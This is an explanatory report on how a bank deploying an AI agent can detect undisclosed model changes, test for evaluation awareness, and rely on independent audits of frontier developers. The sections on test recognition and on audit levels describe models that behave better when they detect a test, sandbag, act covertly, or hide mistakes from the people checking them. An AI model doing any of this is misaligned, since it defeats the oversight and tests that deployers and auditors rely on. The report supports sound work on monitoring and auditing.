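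How a deployer buys a model affects which changes reach the deployer. The GPT-4o update applied to ChatGPT, and the 2026 changes affected Claude Code and two related products but not the interface through which deployers call Claude directly. A bank that called a dated model version and wrote its own instructions would probably have avoided all four changes. The August 2025 faults, however, did affect Anthropic's direct interface. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's, so two banks using the same model at the same time could have been affected to very different degrees.

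### The same version a year later

Facchini could test one OpenAI model twice, which gives more direct evidence on whether old results still apply. Facchini sent 5,400 requests to gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 in September 2025 and repeated them with identical prompts in September 2026. Each request gave the model a start-up's pitch and a profile of its founder, and asked whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied.

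In both years the model invested more in founders who had attended elite universities, but by 2026 this advantage had shrunk by about a fifth. The overall pattern of bias also changed significantly. New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of their hiring software for up to a year, so an audit could still be valid after a change like this had made its figure inaccurate.

The cause is unclear. Facchini suspects that OpenAI changed how it ran the model, but in 2025 the test software did not record which version OpenAI's servers reported using. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 19 OpenAI services in 2025 and found no changes (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). But they counted only large, sudden shifts, and most of Facchini's year came after their study.

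*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found a similar shift in a model whose name had not changed. One part of the bias it measured had halved, while another had stayed the same. In June the model reasoned before answering in 59 per cent of runs, but when the researchers later tried to recreate that set-up, it reasoned every time. A deployer that tracked only one overall score could have missed the shift.

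Facchini's results are also partly reassuring. Every model in the study favoured elite universities, including the models that replaced retired ones. A bank that finds a bias in one model therefore has reason to look for it in the next, though the bank will have to measure the size of the bias again.

### Detecting a change from outside

A deployer can detect some changes to a system by sending it the same messages at different times and comparing the replies. A model may answer the same message differently each time, so the deployer has to compare sets of replies rather than single ones.

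Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an early method for doing this. Their test counts how many positions in two replies contain the same word or part of a word, and uses the count as a measure of similarity. It then calculates

*D* = (average similarity within set A) + (average similarity within set B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B).

If both sets come from the same model, *D* should be close to zero. To check whether a larger value could be due to chance, the tester mixes the two sets, divides them at random many times and recalculates *D* each time. If random divisions rarely produce a value as large as the original, the model has probably changed.

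The same reasoning works for decisions. Suppose the bank sends its agent 100 borderline refund requests in March and the agent grants 60. In June it grants 75 of a similar set of 100. If the bank shuffled all 200 decisions into two random groups of 100, a gap of 15 or more would appear about 3% of the time, so the agent is probably now more likely to grant refunds.

Gao and colleagues' test typically detected a deliberate change to a model 77 per cent of the time, using 25 prompts and about ten replies to each. They then tested 31 commercial services that sold access to Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Each test cost less than a dollar, and eleven of the services gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

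The bank cannot make that comparison, because nobody has published the weights of its model. It can compare the model only with samples it collected earlier. It can use these to show that the model has changed since March, but not that the vendor was supplying the right model then. The bank has to collect the samples when it validates the agent, because it can't collect them after the vendor has changed something.

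Later methods made frequent checks much cheaper. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" and compared the probabilities the model assigned to its possible next words. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) needed only the first word of the reply, because it used prompts on which the model was almost evenly split between two words. Even a small change to the model can then make one word clearly more likely. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed set of prompts and compared the short replies, with 800 requests for each check.

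| Study | Services monitored | Changes found |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities, 2025 | 189, for more than four months | 37 suspected changes, at least 34 of them to open models |
| Near-tied prompts, 2026 | 53, for 23 days | 8 lasting changes |
| Short replies, 2026 | One open model, Kimi K2, from several vendors | Almost constant change at one vendor; none at the model's developer |

Some of these findings have outside support. One of the eight changes in the 2026 study matched a public notice that a hosting company, Together AI, had replaced one Mistral model with another. When Leshin and colleagues detected a change at the vendor Parasail, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed.

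The cheapest methods may not work for the bank's model. Only 23 per cent of the services on one large marketplace returned word probabilities. Hourly checks with the near-tie method cost about 50 cents a year, but the researchers tested it on inexpensive models. It also failed on two services that hid the model's reasoning, as many providers of frontier models do.

These methods are also so sensitive that they detect changes that don't matter to the bank, and they cannot identify what changed. The bank should use one as an alarm, then rerun its own test messages to check whether the agent still gets fees and refunds right. If it checked every week and reacted to any result that chance would produce less than 5 per cent of the time, it would have two or three false alarms a year. Leshin and colleagues avoid many of these by accumulating evidence over several checks before they declare a change.

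A deployer can still miss short or rare faults. The faulty GPT-4o update lasted from a Thursday to the following Tuesday, so a check every Wednesday would have missed it. The misrouting of Claude at first affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, which would be about 22 a day for an agent as busy as the bank's. A test of 300 messages would have included two or three misrouted requests, too few to distinguish from the agent's ordinary mistakes.

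These methods also cannot guarantee that a vendor is honest. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a vendor determined to hide a change could defeat a test based only on replies. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test designed to make this harder, but focuses on vendors of open models.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can behave differently in a test even if nobody has changed it. Tests often contain invented companies, unusually convenient opportunities to misbehave, or instructions no real customer would give. A model that has learned to associate these features with tests may behave better in tests than in use.

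Researchers have measured models' ability to tell tests from real use in different ways. Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models test conversations and real ones and asked which were tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. Anthropic reported that in about 13 per cent of conversations in one set of automated tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said that it might be in a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used detectors that read a model's internal activity, which separated test prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.7 for all six models studied.

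These figures aren't comparable, because a model that can identify tests when asked may not do so unprompted, and a detector can find information that the model never uses. A model's remarks about being tested are a poor measure because it may recognise a test without mentioning it, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) warns that rates based on such remarks may be unreliable. Developers also use different measures, so a bank can't use their published rates to rank vendors.

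The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Model Organism* describes an experiment by Schoen and colleagues (2025) in which adding thoughts about being tested to a model's reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it acted covertly. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did. Both findings could be right, since the effect may depend on the model and the behaviour.

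At least one outside evaluator has declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the tests, according to *A Calibrated Instrument*. Anthropic disclosed this in a 2026 document. The evaluator was right not to offer false assurance, but its decision left customers without an independent assessment.

Whether the model recognises a test probably matters least for simple accuracy. An agent with an old price list will misquote a fee either way. Recognition matters more for conduct that a developer's safety training discourages, such as ignoring a restriction or concealing a mistake. The bank has particular trouble noticing these failures once the system is in use.

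### Tests drawn from real traffic

Supporters of internal testing can reply that the bank's tests can consist of real customers' messages, sent through the system that customers use. A model can detect a test only from the information it receives, so if that information is the same as in normal use, the model has no basis for behaving differently.

The first stage of the bank's pilot, when the agent drafts replies for staff to send, comes close to this. It comes closest when the agent only has to answer a question. If the agent tries to issue a refund, the bank must either let the payment go through or simulate the result, and a simulation may contain clues. Old messages can contain clues too, such as blanks where the bank has removed customers' names.

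Real traffic also includes few of the situations that worry the bank most, such as a customer trying to trick the agent or the agent having a chance to conceal an expensive mistake. The bank's separate set of hard cases can cover these, but a model can more easily recognise invented cases as tests. Tests drawn from real traffic therefore narrow the gap between testing and use most for common failures.

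Monitoring lets the bank compare the agent's failure rate in tests with its rate in use. Suppose staff find three wrong fees in 3,000 test replies and twelve in 3,000 replies to customers. If the true rates were the same, a difference that large would occur by chance only about four times in a hundred. The agent may have recognised the tests, the vendor may have changed the model, or the test messages may have been too easy. The bank can conclude that its test results are too optimistic without knowing which of these happened.

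This comparison works only for failures that staff can recognise. If the agent hid a mistake well enough to fool the people checking its replies, the failure rate measured in use would be lower than the true rate. A deployer that sees only a summary of the model's reasoning is less likely to catch such a mistake.

### What needs the developer's cooperation

A deployer that saved samples when it validated its agent can detect most lasting changes in common behaviour without help. It can notice a broken format within minutes, measure whether refunds have become more generous, and switch to staff or another model while it investigates. But it cannot restore the old version itself, so it depends on the vendor to keep that version running or reverse the change.

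The deployer also needs the vendor to explain what happened. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues asked four companies about suspected changes to their services. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it made changes regularly. Without an explanation, the bank may not know whether to rewrite its instructions, repeat all its tests or wait for a fix.

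Vendors also need information from customers. Anthropic's privacy rules limit when its engineers can read conversations, which made the 2025 faults harder to find. Specific examples from users helped the company isolate the faults. A bank that keeps good logs could supply such examples after removing its customers' details.

Only the vendor can prove that it is still running the system the bank tested. Ristea and Mavroudis describe one way to do this, called attestation. The vendor would run the model in a protected area of its hardware, which would sign each reply with a key tied to the exact weights and software. Any change to either would produce a different record, which the bank could check without seeing the weights. The bank would still have to trust the vendor to set the system up honestly, and the equipment to do this on a commercial scale does not yet exist.

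Test recognition is the hardest problem for a deployer to investigate alone, because the most direct check requires access to the model's internals. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. The bank cannot run that check through an interface, but the developer could, and so could an outside examiner if the developer gave them enough access.

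## The case for independent auditors who inspect for everyone

The main attraction of independent auditing is that an outside examiner with enough access could check whether a model can tell when it is being tested, and every deployer of that model could use the result. A frontier developer cannot open its records to thousands of customers, most of whom could not interpret them. The developer is also right to keep some details confidential, such as how its safety filters work, because criminals could exploit them. A few qualified auditors could examine those details in private and publish their conclusions, as accountants check a company's books for investors who never see its invoices.

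Sharing an inspection also saves money. Suppose 5,000 organisations use a developer's model and each spends £20,000 on inspecting the developer. Together they would spend £100 million, and each would get a few weeks' work at most. A single £1 million audit would cost each organisation £200 and could be much more thorough. European financial firms already share audits of their cloud suppliers for similar reasons.

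Supporters of independent auditing agree with the supporters of inspection that somebody has to examine more than a model's outputs, but they don't think the bank has to do it. They accept that the developer knows the model best, but want someone else to check what the developer tells customers.

### What the auditors would examine

Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed proposal in January 2026. Outside experts would use non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. Many of the contributors work for organisations that test models or promote auditing, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in demand for such work.

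The audits would cover four categories of risk. The first is deliberate misuse, such as a criminal using a model to plan a cyberattack. The second is unintended behaviour, such as an agent permanently deleting important files. The third is information security, which covers the theft of a model's weights or of customers' data. The fourth is "emergent social phenomena", which include emotional dependence on AI and conversations that encourage self-harm.

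To check whether these categories missed anything important, Brundage and colleagues compared them with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The categories covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier AI and those that caused no very significant harm, such as invented citations in a book on machine learning. The second exception matters to the bank because its most common problem, misquoted fees, resembles invented citations, so auditors who followed this scheme might never look at it.

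The auditors would examine the whole company, not just one model, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. A developer runs many versions of its models, and an internal tool may have wider permissions than the product the auditors tested. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat may help with them once it is part of an agent that breaks a job into small steps. A company may protect its public interface well but leave the computers that store the weights exposed. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

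Auditors would also look at the developer's computing hardware and management. Computing power that nobody can account for might point to an undisclosed training run. Interviews might reveal that staff sign off safety tests early to meet a launch date.

Even for a bank that uses only one model, a finding that the developer tests each release properly should stay useful for longer than a finding about one release, because vendors replace models every few months.

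### Four levels of assurance

An audit can involve two weeks of questions or years of surveillance, and readers need to know what it involved. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which grade audits by how much their conclusions depend on trusting the company. Auditors at each level also get all the access given at lower levels.

| Level and typical length | What the auditors see | What they take on trust | What they might conclude |
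|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited: a few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an interface, with its reasoning and word probabilities; selected documents and staff | Most of what the company tells them | They found no evidence of a particular danger in the time they had |
| 2, moderate: several months or more | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them | They reproduced the company's tests, and the company followed its release procedure |
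| 3, high: several years | All the models' weights and training data; internal messages about safety; any system or decision they ask about | That the monitoring equipment works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size |
| 4, very high: continuous | Tamper-evident records from all the company's computers; the hardware itself; sites they can visit at short notice | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even if it has tried to evade them |

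At level 1, auditors could find a dangerous ability that shows up in standard tests, or an obvious conflict between a company's policies and its documents. They would probably miss an ability that takes skill to draw out, and they could not tell whether staff follow the written procedures. The bank would learn a little more than it does from a system card, mainly because someone other than the developer had run some of the tests.

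Level 2 would help the bank much more, because the auditors would rely mainly on evidence they had gathered themselves. They could repeat a sample of the developer's tests to check whether it had published only its best results. They would also check that the model they examined is the one customers receive, which a deployer cannot do alone.

Auditors at level 2 would also use a model's internals to look for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in a test). The experiments with planted faults give little reason to expect auditors to find it reliably. A company that kept a whole system secret could probably deceive them too.

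By level 3, auditors would follow important decisions as the company made them, and someone other than the company would have to pay for the work. Level 4 is for situations in which each side assumes the other will cheat, and it borrows from the verification of arms-control treaties. Brundage and colleagues suggest it might one day support an agreement on AI between the United States and China, but a bank choosing a customer-service agent does not need it.

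They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to become practical by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in common methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but were unsure about both.

Cost is probably not the main obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1, $1 million or more at level 2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. A company that sells to thousands of businesses can afford those sums. At the higher levels, confirming that nothing is missing is a harder problem than cost, since an employee could carry a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick.

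### Who tests models now

Outside testing in 2026 is mostly at level 1 or below. When Brundage and colleagues reviewed the field in December 2025, most evaluators had only the same access as ordinary customers. Developers negotiated a separate, confidential contract with each evaluator, and some system cards did not name the evaluators. Most evaluations tested a model at a single point in time, and few looked at how the company managed risk.

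A small group of organisations gets more access than this. Hurel and colleagues describe their specialities in a 2026 study for the security think tank RUSI on how to give outsiders access safely. Besides METR, the group includes Apollo Research, which looks for models that secretly pursue their own goals, and Irregular, which specialises in cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models under voluntary agreements and has focused on national security since 2025.

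METR's review of Claude Mythos 5.1 is an example of what currently counts as good access. The review lasted ten days, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed it off. It roughly fits level 1, at the short end of that level's range of durations. Brundage and colleagues count an earlier METR review, of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, among the first audits at that level.

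Even limited testing can improve a model. According to Brundage and colleagues, the British and American institutes have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. This is good evidence that outsiders notice problems insiders miss, though it doesn't show how many problems both missed.

How freely evaluators can publish depends on their contracts. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for pre-release testing. The AI Evaluator Forum, set up to develop common practices, has written a standard, AEF-1, under which evaluators disclose their identity, the limits on their access, any restrictions on publication and their conflicts of interest. A reader of a system card could use that list to judge how much an outside test is worth.

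### Promises and laws

In June 2026 the American government was pressing Meta to submit its models for outside review. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the company as the last holdout among the major American developers. OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting their models, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026).

In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that bringing in independent evaluators and advisers was the industry's best practice. According to 凤凰网's *扎克伯格发声：AI安全应靠独立评估方，而非放缓发展* (2026), a Chinese report relaying Bloomberg, he added that Meta had slowed work on its Muse AI tools without first asking competitors to check theirs. EFE's *Mark Zuckerberg apuesta por evaluadores independientes para analizar las IA* (2026) presents his position as an alternative to slowing AI development, which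 other executives had been calling for.

Two weeks later Zuckerberg signed a White House accord with President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised to work with an "independent external auditor", who would assess whether its internal controls were working. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing".

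On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to having minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by then. The auditors will therefore start before the companies have finished deciding what the auditors should check. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no deadline applies to the auditors' work itself.

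The accord may do little for deployers. The auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and apparently nothing obliges the company to publish them. If the reports stay private, the bank will know only that an audit took place.

Some American states have gone further. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* describes laws that Illinois, California and Virginia passed in 2026. Illinois requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, and sets rules on what auditors can see and what the company must publish. California's governor signed two laws on auditors in September 2026, as StateScoop reported in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). One sets up groups to write standards for auditors, and the other creates a state register and bars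 anyone not on it from selling AI audits. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. The Coalition campaigned for audits and advised lawmakers on some of these bills, so it describes the laws as a supporter.

Illinois's audits look the most useful to the bank because it could read some of the results. Their value will depend on the standards auditors measure a developer against. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with detailed accounting rules that many companies share. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Brundage and colleagues observe that regulations generally require a developer to have a safety policy but contain few substantive standards for it. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a developer had followed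 its framework even if the framework required very little.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the White House accord, each developer hires its own auditor. An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Evaluators who work without pay, as METR did on Mythos 5.1, avoid part of this problem, but they still need the developer to invite them back.

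Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards. A lead auditor should own no shares in the company being audited, and people who move between a developer and an auditing firm should wait before working on that developer's audits. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can. A non-profit oversight body would inspect the auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation. Its standards would need government approval.

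They also want to stop auditors from depending too heavily on one client. Other professions often limit any one client to 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees, a limit that would be hard to meet in such a small industry. A firm that audited only the six companies in the accord, for equal fees, would get about 17 per cent of its fees from each.

The history of financial auditing suggests that such a limit would not be enough. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, which went bankrupt in 2001 after hiding huge debts, and the scandal destroyed the auditor too. Enron had paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, less than 1 per cent of the firm's worldwide revenue. But more than half of that was for consulting and other non-audit work, and the local partners who handled the account had a great deal to lose. A ban on selling other services to audit clients, which Brundage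 and colleagues also support, would have addressed that conflict more directly.

The most thorough solution is for someone other than the developer to choose and pay the auditor, for example a public body funded by a levy on all developers. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards such alternatives by the end of 2026, but the accord's companies will be hiring their own auditors by then.

Governments could also do the auditing. The European Commission has the legal power to demand a model's weights, which no private auditor has. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to recruit enough specialists and keep up with the technology, and that one institution should not have so much power over AI. The record of the UK's AI Security Institute suggests that a well-funded government body can do at least part of the work.

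### Too few auditors and too many releases

Few people know enough about frontier models to audit them, and many of these people work for developers or own shares in them. An auditor also needs specialists in biology, cybersecurity and company management, and no single organisation is likely to have them all. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor assemble a team from several organisations and take responsibility for its conclusions. Former employees of a developer could do narrow technical jobs, and academics could join after training.

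These are sensible ways to increase the number of auditors, but they will take longer than the four weeks the accord's companies gave themselves. The threat of lawsuits might also deter auditors. If a developer's share price fell after a critical report, a small firm could face a claim far larger than its fee, so it might turn down the riskiest models. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who work in good faith, with conditions to ensure that somebody remains liable if things go wrong.

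Models also change faster than auditors can examine them. If an auditor had begun a three-month examination of a model that Anthropic or OpenAI released in early September 2026, the company would have been selling a replacement before the auditor finished. Even before a model is replaced, a change to its filters or hidden instructions could make a finding wrong within days.

Brundage and colleagues would time each check by how quickly the thing being checked changes. Auditors might review a company's management once or twice a year, examine each major release or serious incident as it happens, and use software to monitor the model's behaviour continuously. Each certificate would state the version and settings it covered, and would lapse if they changed materially. A lapsed certificate is more useful to the bank than an outdated one that still looks valid. But there is no agreed threshold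 for how big a change must be before a certificate lapses. If the threshold is too low, certificates will lapse constantly and deployers will start to ignore the lapses.

### Access without leaks

Developers worry that auditors could leak the secrets they are there to check. Hurel and colleagues identified seven risks through three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of whom worked for frontier developers:

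- someone steals the model;
- someone reconstructs its abilities from its answers;
- someone tampers with it;
- someone learns how to get round its safeguards;
- an evaluator exposes information by accident;
- an attacker steals an evaluator's login details;
- an evaluator's access continues after the work is over.

Any of these could help someone turn the model into a weapon. Hurel and colleagues rate how serious each risk is for six types of access, from sending questions to working with the developer's computing infrastructure. They match the risks with precautions and say whether the developer, the evaluator or both should take them. The precautions follow established security principles, such as giving people only the access they need, for a limited time, and planning as if an attacker will get in. The ratings are based on expert opinion rather than a count of past leaks, so they are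 more useful for planning an audit than for deciding whether audits are too dangerous.

Many of the precautions exist in other industries. Auditors can work at the developer's offices or on laptops it monitors. Companies negotiating a merger let a separate "clean team" read their confidential files and keep its members out of commercial decisions. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a more technical method, in which protected hardware runs the evaluation so that neither side sees the other's secrets. This protects the evaluators too, because a developer that saw their questions could train its next model on them. Brundage and colleagues report that the trials had used only small systems not in commercial use.

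The danger of leaks is a strong reason to limit who can handle a model's weights, but a much weaker reason to withhold test logs and incident reports, which an auditor can read in a locked room. Those records contain most of what a bank would want an auditor to check, so developers could allow a good deal of useful inspection without giving auditors access to the weights.

### Wirecard and false comfort

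An audit can also do harm by making people less careful. In June 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion on its balance sheet probably did not exist. The accounting firm EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for about ten years. For several of those years EY reportedly relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee rather than asking the bank that supposedly held much of the money. EY said it was the victim of an elaborate fraud.

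Brundage and colleagues mention Wirecard alongside Enron as an example of what happens when auditors depend on a few large clients. Wirecard seems a better example of auditors accepting evidence from the company they are examining. Auditors at level 1 do this, and auditors at level 2 still do it to some extent. EY, Wirecard's auditor, could have checked the company's evidence by contacting one bank. AI auditors have a harder task because no outside party holds a record of what a developer's model can do.

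American aviation regulators similarly let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people before governments grounded the aircraft.

Supporters of auditing reply that the assurance levels exist to prevent false comfort. Readers can learn not to expect too much from a report that states its level and what the auditors had to take on trust. This helps careful readers, but financial auditors have spent decades explaining that they do not guarantee the absence of fraud, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the public still expects that guarantee. A salesperson is likely to say that a model is "independently audited" and leave out the level.

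If 5,000 deployers rely on one audit report, anything the auditors missed exposes all of them at once. Deployers that keep testing their own systems may catch such a mistake, so the bank has a reason to keep testing even if it trusts the auditors.

### What an audit report would tell the bank

The bank would probably see only a summary. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full report to the developer's board, its senior executives and, in some cases, regulators. The public summary would give the scope, the assurance level and the conclusions, and the auditor would confirm that it was fair. It would contain less detail than many system cards, but someone other than the developer would vouch for it.

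The next table assumes that auditors have completed a level 2 audit of the developer whose model the bank uses.

| The bank's question | What the audit could tell it | What the bank would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer leave out bad test results? | Whether the auditors found any omissions in the tests they sampled | Check which tests those were |
| Is the vendor supplying the model that the auditors examined? | Yes or no, for the versions and sales channels they covered | Check that it buys the same version through the same channel, and rerun its own messages regularly |
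| Can a customer trick the agent into a refund? | How well the model and its filters resisted the auditors' attacks | Attack its own agent, with the vendor's permission, and cap refunds |
| Does the model behave better when it recognises a test? | Perhaps, though auditors could easily miss it | Compare failures in tests with failures in use |
| How often will the agent misquote a fee? | Nothing | Test the agent on its own customers' messages |
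| Can the agent open the wrong customer's account? | Nothing | Restrict the agent's permissions and test them |

Brundage and colleagues agree that deployers would still need to assess their own systems. Their proposal does not cover companies that only use models, and they describe audits of developers as one layer among several. They argue that an audit of a deployer cannot be fully credible unless someone has audited the underlying model.

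An audit could also help the bank if a customer sued, because the bank could point to the report as evidence that it had chosen its model with reasonable care. The AI Underwriting Company, some of whose staff contributed to the proposal, has put forward an insurance standard that takes audits into account, so the bank might get better cover by choosing an audited model. Neither benefit would make the auditor responsible for the agent's mistakes.

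Before relying on a report, the bank should find out who paid for it, what the auditors asked to see and did not get, and which changes would make the certificate lapse. It should also check whether the auditors tested the model with the filters and settings that customers use. If they tested it only in a form the bank cannot buy, their findings are weak evidence of how the agent that answers the bank's customers will behave.
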